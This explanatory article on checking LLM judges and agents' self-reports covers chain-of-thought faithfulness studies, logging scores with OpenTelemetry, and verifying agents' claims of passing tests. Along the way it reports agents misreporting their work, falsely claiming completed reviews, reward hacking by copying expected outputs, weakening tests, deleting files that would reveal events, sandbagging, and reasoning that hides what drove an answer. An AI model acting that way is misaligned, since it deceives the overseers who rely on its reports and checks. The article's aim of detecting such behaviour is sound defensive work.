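These tests cover only the details that someone thought to change. A judge that ignores signatures may still react to a logo or a customer's name. The rates also describe the judge's behaviour on average, so the team can't tell from a verdict shift rate of 30% which records a label affected. To check a particular record, the team has to rerun it several times with the label and several times without it.

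A support team can test a judge that scores single replies by having it score 100 replies signed "Senior Returns Specialist", score the same replies signed "Trainee", and then score one of the versions again to measure random variation. If the signature changes the scores, the best fix is to have software delete it before the judge sees the reply. Telling the judge to ignore signatures may help, but the team would have to rerun the test to find out.

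### How an explanation affects a second judge

A wrong explanation can do more damage if the team passes it to another model. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that can read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

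The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, all from GPT-5.4 mini, which also wrote the explanations. Some were plain justifications, some were the step-by-step reasoning it had produced along with the answer, and some used persuasion techniques such as flattery or threats. The table gives the average for the 14 judges:

| | No explanation | Plain | Step by step | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
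| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

A plain justification cut the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points, and step-by-step reasoning cut it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

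A judge's accuracy can rise while it gets worse at catching errors. Without explanations, Gemma-3-27B rejected 39 of the 96 wrong answers and accepted 56 of the 84 right ones, so 95 of its 180 verdicts were correct. With plain explanations, it rejected only 29 wrong answers but accepted 69 right ones, so 98 verdicts were correct. In the terms used for the support judge, its sensitivity rose and its specificity fell.

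Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure separately how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts any answer. The explanations made judges more willing to accept answers, but on average there was no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong ones.

Two controls suggest that the content of the explanation led judges to accept more answers. Empty text that sounded like an explanation made judges slightly more likely to reject answers, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to do so. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36% to 39% were accepted once a plausible explanation was attached. With the empty text, 10% were accepted, which gives a rough idea of the random variation.

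Persuasive explanations affected some judges much more than others. The rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points for the eight open models and by about 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, though explanations did sway Luna on a separate set of images. Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges. On easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of wrong answers without persuasive explanations and 77% with them.

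Telling the judge to be conservative or to work out its own answer first improved the average but didn't help every model. The conservative instruction raised Gemma-3-12B's rate of rejecting wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

These judges were reading images and someone else's answer, so the numbers may not apply to a text judge that reads another judge's explanation. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested a closer case, in which judges inspected records of an AI agent's work. Telling the judges that the work had succeeded or failed changed their verdicts. The effect was largest when the statement came from a supposed expert and smallest, but still substantial, when it came from an earlier LLM judge. False claims of failure usually did more harm than false claims of success, so passing on a harsh verdict to another judge is risky too.

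The support team might add a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes. If the second judge reads the first one's explanation, "The reply gives the return period stated in the policy", it may accept the score of 5 without comparing the return periods in the reply and the policy. If the averages from the image study applied, a second judge that would catch 42 of 100 wrongly approved replies without the explanation would catch only about 30 after reading it. The two judges would also agree more often, which could look like better reliability on a dashboard.

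The second judge should therefore see only the customer's question, the reply and the policy page, and the software should store the second score before anyone compares it with the first. If the team also wants to check the first explanation, it can turn its claim into a question, such as "How many days does the policy give for opened headphones, and how many does the reply give?" In *Grounded but Not Immune*, asking a judge to check for a problem swayed it far less than telling it the problem was there.

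## How far written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

In most of the cue tests on judges, the explanation came after the verdict, so it couldn't have affected it. Stated reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, can affect the answer. It is therefore more likely to reflect how the model reached a score, though it may not. Researchers have tested whether it does by planting hints, altering the reasoning and examining the model's internal activity.

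### Plausible, correct and faithful reasoning

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. For stated reasoning, this comes down to three requirements:

| Requirement | How the headphones judge could fail it |
|---|---|
| The reasoning affects the answer | The judge writes three steps about the return period but would have given a 5 whatever they contained |
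| It includes the important causes | The signature raised the score, and the reasoning doesn't mention it |
| It describes the causes correctly | The reasoning claims a comparison with the policy, but the judge reacted only to the reply's confident tone |

Faithful reasoning doesn't have to list every computation inside the model, only the causes that matter.

All three failures could look plausible, meaning that the text reads like a good reason for the score. Correctness is also a separate matter, because a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. Barez and colleagues describe a model that works out a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the true value of 13 without mentioning the change. The 13 must have come from computation that the text leaves out. A careful reader could spot that gap, but most gaps can't be detected from the text.

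### Planting hints

In a hint experiment, a researcher asks a model a question with a known answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. The researcher then takes the cases where the model switches to that option and checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. They arranged multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern to a wrong answer and never mentioned it in their reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

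Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints. For any given question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option.

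Hints in the text led models to switch answers 10,276 times, and Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, Young searched for phrases such as "professor said" and sent any reasoning without a match to a panel of three models.

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
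|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second. The two differ most on the professor hint, probably because a phrase search accepts reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the same option on other grounds. Model rankings also depend on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh (68.3%) according to Sonnet and first (98.9%) by the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B falls from third to ninth. These figures don't support Young's description of the relative rankings as stable.

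DeepSeek-R1's rate has varied just as widely. It was 39% in Anthropic's experiment, 59% in a 2025 study by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the method. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the provider may have updated the model between the two experiments. An acknowledgement rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would handle a differently worded hint, and even weaker evidence of how it would handle a signature on a support reply.

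The kind of hint matters too. By Sonnet's count, the models most often acknowledged hints that involved cheating, and least often acknowledged an expert's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer. Young also cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. "Senior Returns Specialist" is closer to an expert's opinion than to a hint that involves cheating, so a support team shouldn't count on the higher rates.

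Chance may explain part of the lowest rate. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that switched to the hinted option by chance would count as influenced by a hint it had no reason to mention. The sixth hint gives a rough ceiling on these chance switches. It moved the wrong option to the first position without adding any text, and only 186 of 5,976 answers switched. If 186 of the 650 switches for the "earlier conversation" hint were due to chance, the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

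Young also searched the thinking and the final answer separately for keywords related to the hint. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a reply that contains only a letter can't acknowledge the hint. Either way, a team that stores only the final answer may lose the only text that mentioned what caused it.

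A high acknowledgement rate would still leave most of the reasoning untested, because a model can mention a hint among steps that had no effect on its answer. Zaman and Srivastava argued in 2025 that a low rate can make reasoning look less faithful than it is, because reasoning may reflect a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

### Changing the reasoning

Editing experiments test whether the reasoning affects the answer. With an open-weight model, software can change a step in the reasoning and have the model continue from the altered text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. They found that its effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

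A support team could change "The policy gives 30 days" to "The policy gives 60 days" in its judge's reasoning and leave the policy page unchanged. If the score rises from 2 to 5, the sentence probably affected it. If the score stays at 2, the reasoning may not have affected the score, or the judge may have used the correct number from the policy page, which is still in the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe such redundancy as common in language models, where one route to an answer can take over when another fails. They also warn that an edit can produce text the model would never have written, so the answer may change only because the text is unusual.

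Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for tests that don't need a new hint or edit for every task. Information in faithful reasoning should travel from the prompt to the reasoning and from there to the answer, without a shortcut from prompt to answer. Writing P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, they set three conditions:

```
sufficiency:    H(A | C) is low
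completeness:   I(P; A | C) is close to 0
necessity:      changing C changes A
```

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading only the reasoning. I(P; A | C) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt then removes.

Suppose half of a batch of replies carry the "Senior Returns Specialist" signature. The judge writes identical reasoning for every reply, then gives a 5 to those with the signature and a 2 to the rest. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which score will follow, so the uncertainty is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Reading the prompt removes all of it:

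```
I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) - H(A | P, C) = 1 - 0 = 1 bit
```

The reasoning is incomplete because the signature affects the score without passing through the text. The formula also implies that reasoning which fully determines the answer must be complete. Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent, but the first two are independent only because the team measures sufficiency with a different model.

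One set of measures estimates completeness and necessity by stopping the answer from drawing directly on the prompt or on the reasoning, then recording how far the answer's probabilities shift. Another set uses gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change at each token. If most of that sensitivity is to tokens in the prompt, the model may be bypassing its reasoning.

They checked the measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The sufficiency and gradient measures correctly rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the masking measure of necessity rated it as less faithful. This is enough to distrust the masking measure, but it's a weak test of the others, because a meaningless measure would put two models in the right order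 half the time.

A cause can also affect the score through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. Suppose the signature makes the judge more likely to write "The return period matches the policy", and that sentence then leads to a 5. The reasoning determines the score, and editing the sentence would change the score, so the judge would do well on all three conditions. Yet the sentence is false, and the reasoning doesn't mention the signature. Only a cue test would reveal the signature's influence.

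### Which steps make a difference

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without editing any of them. They stopped a finished piece of reasoning after every step and had the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that reached the original answer estimates how likely the answer was at that point, and the change from one point to the next is the step's advantage:

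```
advantage = P(original answer | text including the step)
          - P(original answer | text before the step)
```

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two steps that looked almost the same, suggesting in each that it might have made an error and beginning to check. The first step left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second found a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

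Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. Only 1.8% of the steps in one set of maths answers from Qwen3-1.7B met this standard. They asked other models to find these steps by reading the text. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the random error in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum for wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% for correct ones. An engineer who reads a judge's reasoning to find the sentence that decided the score may therefore be guessing, though the experiment doesn't show how well people would do.

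The method also shows how a hint affects the reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 moral dilemmas in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step. With the hint, the outcome was usually close to certain before the reasoning began, even if the reasoning mentioned the hint.

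A step can be necessary and still have a low advantage, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always works out a subtotal correctly, restarting it just before the subtotal will produce the same number again. The step then has an advantage of zero, although the final answer depends on it.

The same point weakens another of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With thinking switched on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But every continuation from the first step includes a fresh round of reasoning, so the result shows only that the model reliably solves these problems when it reasons.

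### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the computation that produced an answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of the study, some of the model's internal features worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while others did calculations. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

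The model gave its description after the answer, so this case is better evidence about explanations written after the fact, such as an explanation field below the score. Barez and colleagues instead treat it as a failure of stated reasoning.

In another example from the study, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. It received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and wrote several steps of working that ended at 4. The 0.8 in one of those steps looked like the result of a calculation, but the internal trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

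*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) reports, in Du and colleagues' summary, that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A judge may therefore spend several paragraphs weighing a 3 against a 4 after it has settled on the score. Earlier parts of the text may still have helped to settle it.

Internal traces can reveal causes that researchers didn't think to plant as hints, but they take a lot of work, and a few traced examples can't show how often written reasoning differs from what produced the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the most detailed techniques are hard to apply to large models, while the less demanding ones mostly find correlations. Customers of a commercial API can't use any of these techniques.

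### Is reasoning more faithful when the task requires it?

Barez and colleagues argue that these failures are systematic. A language model works through a problem along many internal routes at once, but its text describes a single sequence of steps, so it will often leave out routes that mattered. Some of their evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, but they expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because these share the same basic design. They conclude that nobody should treat stated reasoning as an explanation without further checks, though it can still be useful for communication and monitoring.

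They also estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on stated reasoning treat it as an account of the model's computation. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the estimate itself relies on an LLM judge. It doesn't measure how often researchers are wrong to trust stated reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If a problem is too long to solve in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so those results are among the causes of the answer. A monitor can also work without a complete explanation, as long as the reasoning contains some sign of the problem it is looking for.

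Du and colleagues' results on maths fit this reply. With thinking off, the Qwen models' responses almost always contained a consequential step when the problems came from the AIME competition, but less often when they were easier school problems. When a hint made the answer nearly certain, most of the reasoning had no measurable effect.

But a hard task can still have an easy shortcut. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing tests it could see. The model learned to copy the expected outputs into a table instead of repairing the program. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned the table in its reasoning and described normal debugging instead. Copying the outputs didn't require written reasoning, even if repairing the program might have. The reply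 therefore holds only if the shortcut also needs written reasoning.

Written reasoning may also help a model simply by giving it more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which, with suitable training, meaningless filler such as rows of dots helped models solve problems they had previously failed.

The evidence supports the reply for some tasks, but also Barez and colleagues' demand that researchers check each case. The reply doesn't fit the headphones judge well, because a capable model can compare two numbers without writing anything down and needs no written reasoning to react to a signature. If the policy required the judge to add up several fees and deadlines, the totals in its reasoning would be more likely to affect the score, but the signature could still influence it unnoticed.

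### Training models to disclose influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets another model predict what would have happened under different conditions. In the main version:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion.
2. It answers the same question without the cue.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
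4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to make the cue's role explicit. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

In one test question, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and adds, "I think the answer is no." Before training, GPT-OSS-120B argued that the act was minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its answer to the user's view, and it again answered no. The training makes the model disclose that it is deferring to the user, but doesn't make it defer less.

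On one set of logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts summarise both kinds of error with the square root of sensitivity times specificity. This measure rose by 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B on general knowledge questions. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points, even though some prompts asked directly for faithful reasoning and one described the test. The method also worked on new cues, where GPT-OSS-120B reached 81%. A version that used only reinforcement learning, without rewriting, levelled off at about 67%.

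The gains were much smaller when the simulator had to predict answers to a related question, such as one with "least" instead of "most". Its accuracy typically rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with related questions, or vice versa. The models also became 1 to 2 points less accurate on the tasks themselves, though Hase and Potts suspect that also rewarding correct answers would prevent this.

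The training also helped less with cues against an option. With Qwen3-235B, the combined measure rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A judge trained this way might disclose that a senior person's signature raised a score but leave out a note that lowered it.

Jia and colleagues change how the model learns instead of what earns a reward. In their most consistent method, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the updates, which discourages the model from learning shortcuts from prompt to answer. In the program-repair task, the trained model still copied the expected outputs, but the table now usually appeared in its reasoning. In another test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths without hints and then gave it wrong ones. It followed them about as often as a model with ordinary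 training, but by the looser of two measures, its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases. With ordinary training, the model disclosed the hints less often over time.

These experiments used models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, and Jia and colleagues don't claim that the methods work on frontier models or subtler shortcuts. Disclosure wouldn't itself make the scores more accurate, but it would still help a support team find and correct the affected ones.

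### Correct answers and faithful reasoning

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested whether faithful reasoning and correct answers go together. They split the reasoning into steps and identify the earlier steps that each one logically requires. They then measure how much the model's prediction of each step depends on the earlier ones, and what share of that dependence the logic of the text doesn't account for:

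```
unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the required steps / total dependence on earlier steps
```

Suppose the fifth step follows logically from the second alone. If removing the third step also makes the fifth much less likely, the model is relying on a connection that is missing from the written argument, and its unfaithfulness goes up.

Across maths problems and questions that required several facts, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, but it was consistently higher when the model was more uncertain about its answer. The measure covers only part of faithfulness, because the whole prompt is available to the model in every calculation. It would miss a signature that affected the score directly, without going through the written reasoning.

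If the result holds for judges, 95% agreement with people doesn't show that a judge's reasons are faithful, and a faithfulness test won't identify which scores are wrong. The link with uncertainty may be more useful, since a team has more reason to doubt the judge's reasoning for a 4 when the judge splits its probability between a 3 and a 4.

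## Using a model's reports about its own work as telemetry

The log that stores the judge's scores may also hold an AI agent's reports on its own work, such as whether its tests passed. A team can check some of these reports against events that software recorded, which gives it some idea of how far to trust the ones it can't check.

### How a score enters the log

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry. Its main unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end, such as a call to a model. An event records something that happened at one moment and can belong to a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event for scores, and the headphones score could look like this:

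```json
{
  "event_name": "gen_ai.evaluation.result",
  "gen_ai.evaluation.name": "factual_accuracy",
  "gen_ai.evaluation.score.value": 5.0,
  "gen_ai.evaluation.score.label": "no_conflict",
  "gen_ai.evaluation.explanation": "The reply gives the return period stated in the policy.",
  "gen_ai.response.id": "reply-4417",
  "judge.model": "judge-2026-09-01",
  "judge.confidence": 0.95,
  "judge.prompt_version": "14",
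  "judge.schema_version": "6"
}
```

The team added the four fields that start with `judge.` because the event has no standard field for confidence or for the model that did the grading. The response ID identifies the reply the judge graded, and the event normally belongs to the span in which the chatbot wrote that reply. Any model name on that span is therefore the chatbot's, so without `judge.model` nobody could tell later which judge gave the 5.

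The standard also covers many of the measured fields described at the start. This table sorts some of the attributes listed in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* by where their values come from:

| Attribute | Kind | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.response.model` | measured | The provider's label for the model that answered |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | measured | The provider's counter |
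| `gen_ai.response.time_to_first_chunk` | measured | A timer in the client software |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | measured | The output of the tool |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | written by the model | A request, which doesn't prove that the tool ran |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` | self-reported, if the evaluator is an LLM judge | A number that the judge wrote |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation` | self-reported, if the evaluator is an LLM judge | Sentences that the judge wrote |

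The last two rows need the condition because the same fields also accept results from ordinary programs. A score from a script that compares two strings and a score from a judge look identical in the log, so a team that uses both should give the two evaluations different names.

Explanations can also contain personal data. OpenTelemetry makes capturing full messages optional because they're likely to contain sensitive information, but it recommends storing the explanation. If the judge quotes a customer's message in its explanation, the quoted text is logged even when message capture is off.

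These conventions are still in development and have moved to their own repository, so field names may change. They also standardise only storage. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, notes that OpenTelemetry represents evaluations but doesn't perform them.

### Checking a claim against the test log

Suppose the support company also has a coding agent that maintains its returns website. At the end of each job, the agent writes a record:

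```json
{ "tests_passed": true, "summary": "Fixed the return form. All tests pass." }
```

Software adds the job number and the ID of the final commit, which is the saved version of the code that the agent delivered. Separately, the test runner logs the commit it tested, how many tests ran, and an exit code, which is 0 if they all passed. A database query can join the two:

```sql
SELECT r.job_id, r.tests_passed, t.exit_code, t.tests_run
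FROM agent_reports AS r
LEFT JOIN last_test_runs AS t
  ON  t.job_id    = r.job_id
  AND t.commit_id = r.commit_id;
```

The `LEFT JOIN` keeps reports that have no matching test run. An ordinary join would drop them, including those from jobs where the agent claimed a pass without running any tests. The query also matches on the commit because an agent can run the tests, edit the code again and then report the earlier result.

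Here are invented results for 1,000 jobs:

| Agent's report | Runner: passed | Runner: failed | No run on the final commit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | 855 | 18 | 27 | 900 |
| `false` | 5 | 60 | 15 | 80 |
| Missing | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 866 | 86 | 48 | 1,000 |

The rate of false reports depends on the denominator:

```
"true" reports that the runner contradicts   = 18 / 900  =  2%
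"true" reports with no run to support them   = 27 / 900  =  3%
failed jobs that the agent reported as true  = 18 / 86   = 21%
```

Most jobs pass, so an agent that wrote `true` every time would contradict the runner in only 8.6% of jobs, which makes the 2% less reassuring than it looks. The 21% is more useful to someone who wants the report to reveal failures. Keeping the 27 unsupported reports separate from the 18 contradicted ones makes sense because some of the missing runs may be logging faults.

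The website should go live only if the runner passed the final commit and ran the expected number of tests. A model's report of `true` shouldn't trigger anything. A report of `false` can reasonably hold a release until someone looks, because a mistaken `false` delays it by only a few minutes. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which models build and improve AI agents, gives some evidence for treating the two differently. It compares the models' final reports with records of what they did. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true rate of mistaken admissions could be as high as about 13%.

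The agent must not be able to write to the runner's log. The team also has to watch for changes to the tests, since an agent can make them pass by weakening them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, found edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the task asked for new tests. It therefore looked more narrowly for removed assertions (the lines that state what a test expects) and for markers that skip a test. It found no skip markers.

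The `tests_passed` field is worth keeping even though the runner already provides the answer, because it is one of the few places where a team can measure how accurately the agent reports its work.

### How often agents misreport their work

Reports about tests may be more accurate than other reports. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex CLI (OpenAI) ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where software could read their tool calls. The study confirmed only 13 overclaims across its four agents. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave small coding jobs to 14 combinations of model and software. In 12 runs each, most combinations never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, and the worst two did so twice.

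Agents' reports are much less reliable in real development work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from conversations between developers and agents and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. It also classified 339 such claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these, 21 (6%) misreported the result of a check, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the code to the wrong place, an error that comparing `tests_passed` with the runner's log would not have caught.

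A check can also succeed without supporting the claim. One agent filtered a checking tool's output to keep only the lines containing "Checked", then reported "All clean." The remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files, but not whether they contained errors, and a later check found an error. Another agent reported that a fix was live and healthy when the health check had tested the previous version.

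Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and to report how they had scoped the review. Software counted a file as seen if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. These are results for some of the 12 models:

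| Model | Saw every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |

Agents that made the false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had seen every file. An LLM judge classified the final reports, so the split between the last two columns is less certain than the first column, which comes from tool calls alone.

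Transluce, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model claimed actions it had not taken. Developers now test their own models for this. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the system card for Claude Fable 5 (the developer's safety report on the model), Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 also falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of Smyth and colleagues' runs. The 4.6% and 39% figures are compatible because summarising coding work is a different task from reviewing many files, but neither can substitute for the rate in a team's own logs.

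Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in one setting doesn't establish reliability in others. This caution applies to all such tests.

Where no measured field exists, another model can check the report against the full record of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built such a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra a list of common errors to look for. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. With only a one-sentence request, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The team wrote both the list of errors and the reference labels, so the detector might do less well against someone else's labels. Because the detector is an LLM judge, its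 counts also need the same correction as any other judge's.

Even the files an agent leaves behind can be misleading. The 2026 paper *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* studied agents that ran unsafe code and found that, in some final reports, they denied events that independent logs had recorded. In some runs, the agent had also deleted or overwritten the file that would have revealed those events. The log therefore has to record events as they happen and be outside the agent's control.

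### Training a model to report its own failures

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to report on itself more accurately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered, it received another message requesting a "confession". The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

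During training, a separate model scored only the honesty of the confession, and that score never affected the reward for the answer. A model that cheated could therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn more by admitting the cheating. The method doesn't need labels showing whether the answer complied. OpenAI assumes that a true account backed by evidence is easier to write than a false one that would convince the scoring model.

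*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hard programming task. If an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick has the higher expected reward. If denying the trick afterwards also succeeds half the time, admitting it is still better as long as the scoring model accepts an honest admission more than half the time. That is likely, because the model that used the trick can show exactly what it did.

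One experiment tested the idea with a scoring model that was bad at counting. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model being trained learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the scoring model accepted the false counts. The same scoring model scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all the failures.

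Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time on average. That appears to be a share of all responses, so it doesn't mean the model confessed 95.6% of its failures. If the model broke an instruction in half of its responses, it hid or missed about 9% of its failures (4.4/50). If it broke an instruction in a fifth of its responses, it hid or missed 22% (4.4/20).

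Most of the missed failures came from genuine confusion, which limits how much confessions could help with the headphones judge. If the judge misread the policy's 30 days as 60, it would sincerely report that it had compared the reply with the policy. Its confession could also omit an influence that no instruction mentions, such as the agent's signature. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the rigid structure of confessions may cause them to miss "unknown-unknowns."

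Their follow-up used an improved version of the training. The untrained model was already fairly good at reporting that nothing was wrong when that was true, so training mainly made it more likely to report actual misbehaviour. Results got worse, however, on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), where the model often reported giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. They also had a monitoring model look for influences such as hints, using either the confession or the stated reasoning, and in many cases it did worse with the confession.

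Adding a field such as `shortcuts_taken` to a schema doesn't by itself reproduce the method, because nobody has trained the model to be honest in that field. OpenAI also describes its work as a small proof of concept. If the agent admits to something in the field, the team has good reason to inspect the job, but an empty field is weak evidence that the agent did everything it should have.

### Reports about internal states

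Test logs can confirm or refute a model's claim about tests, but there is usually no such record of the model's internal state. Researchers get around this by creating an internal state themselves, so they know what a correct report would contain.

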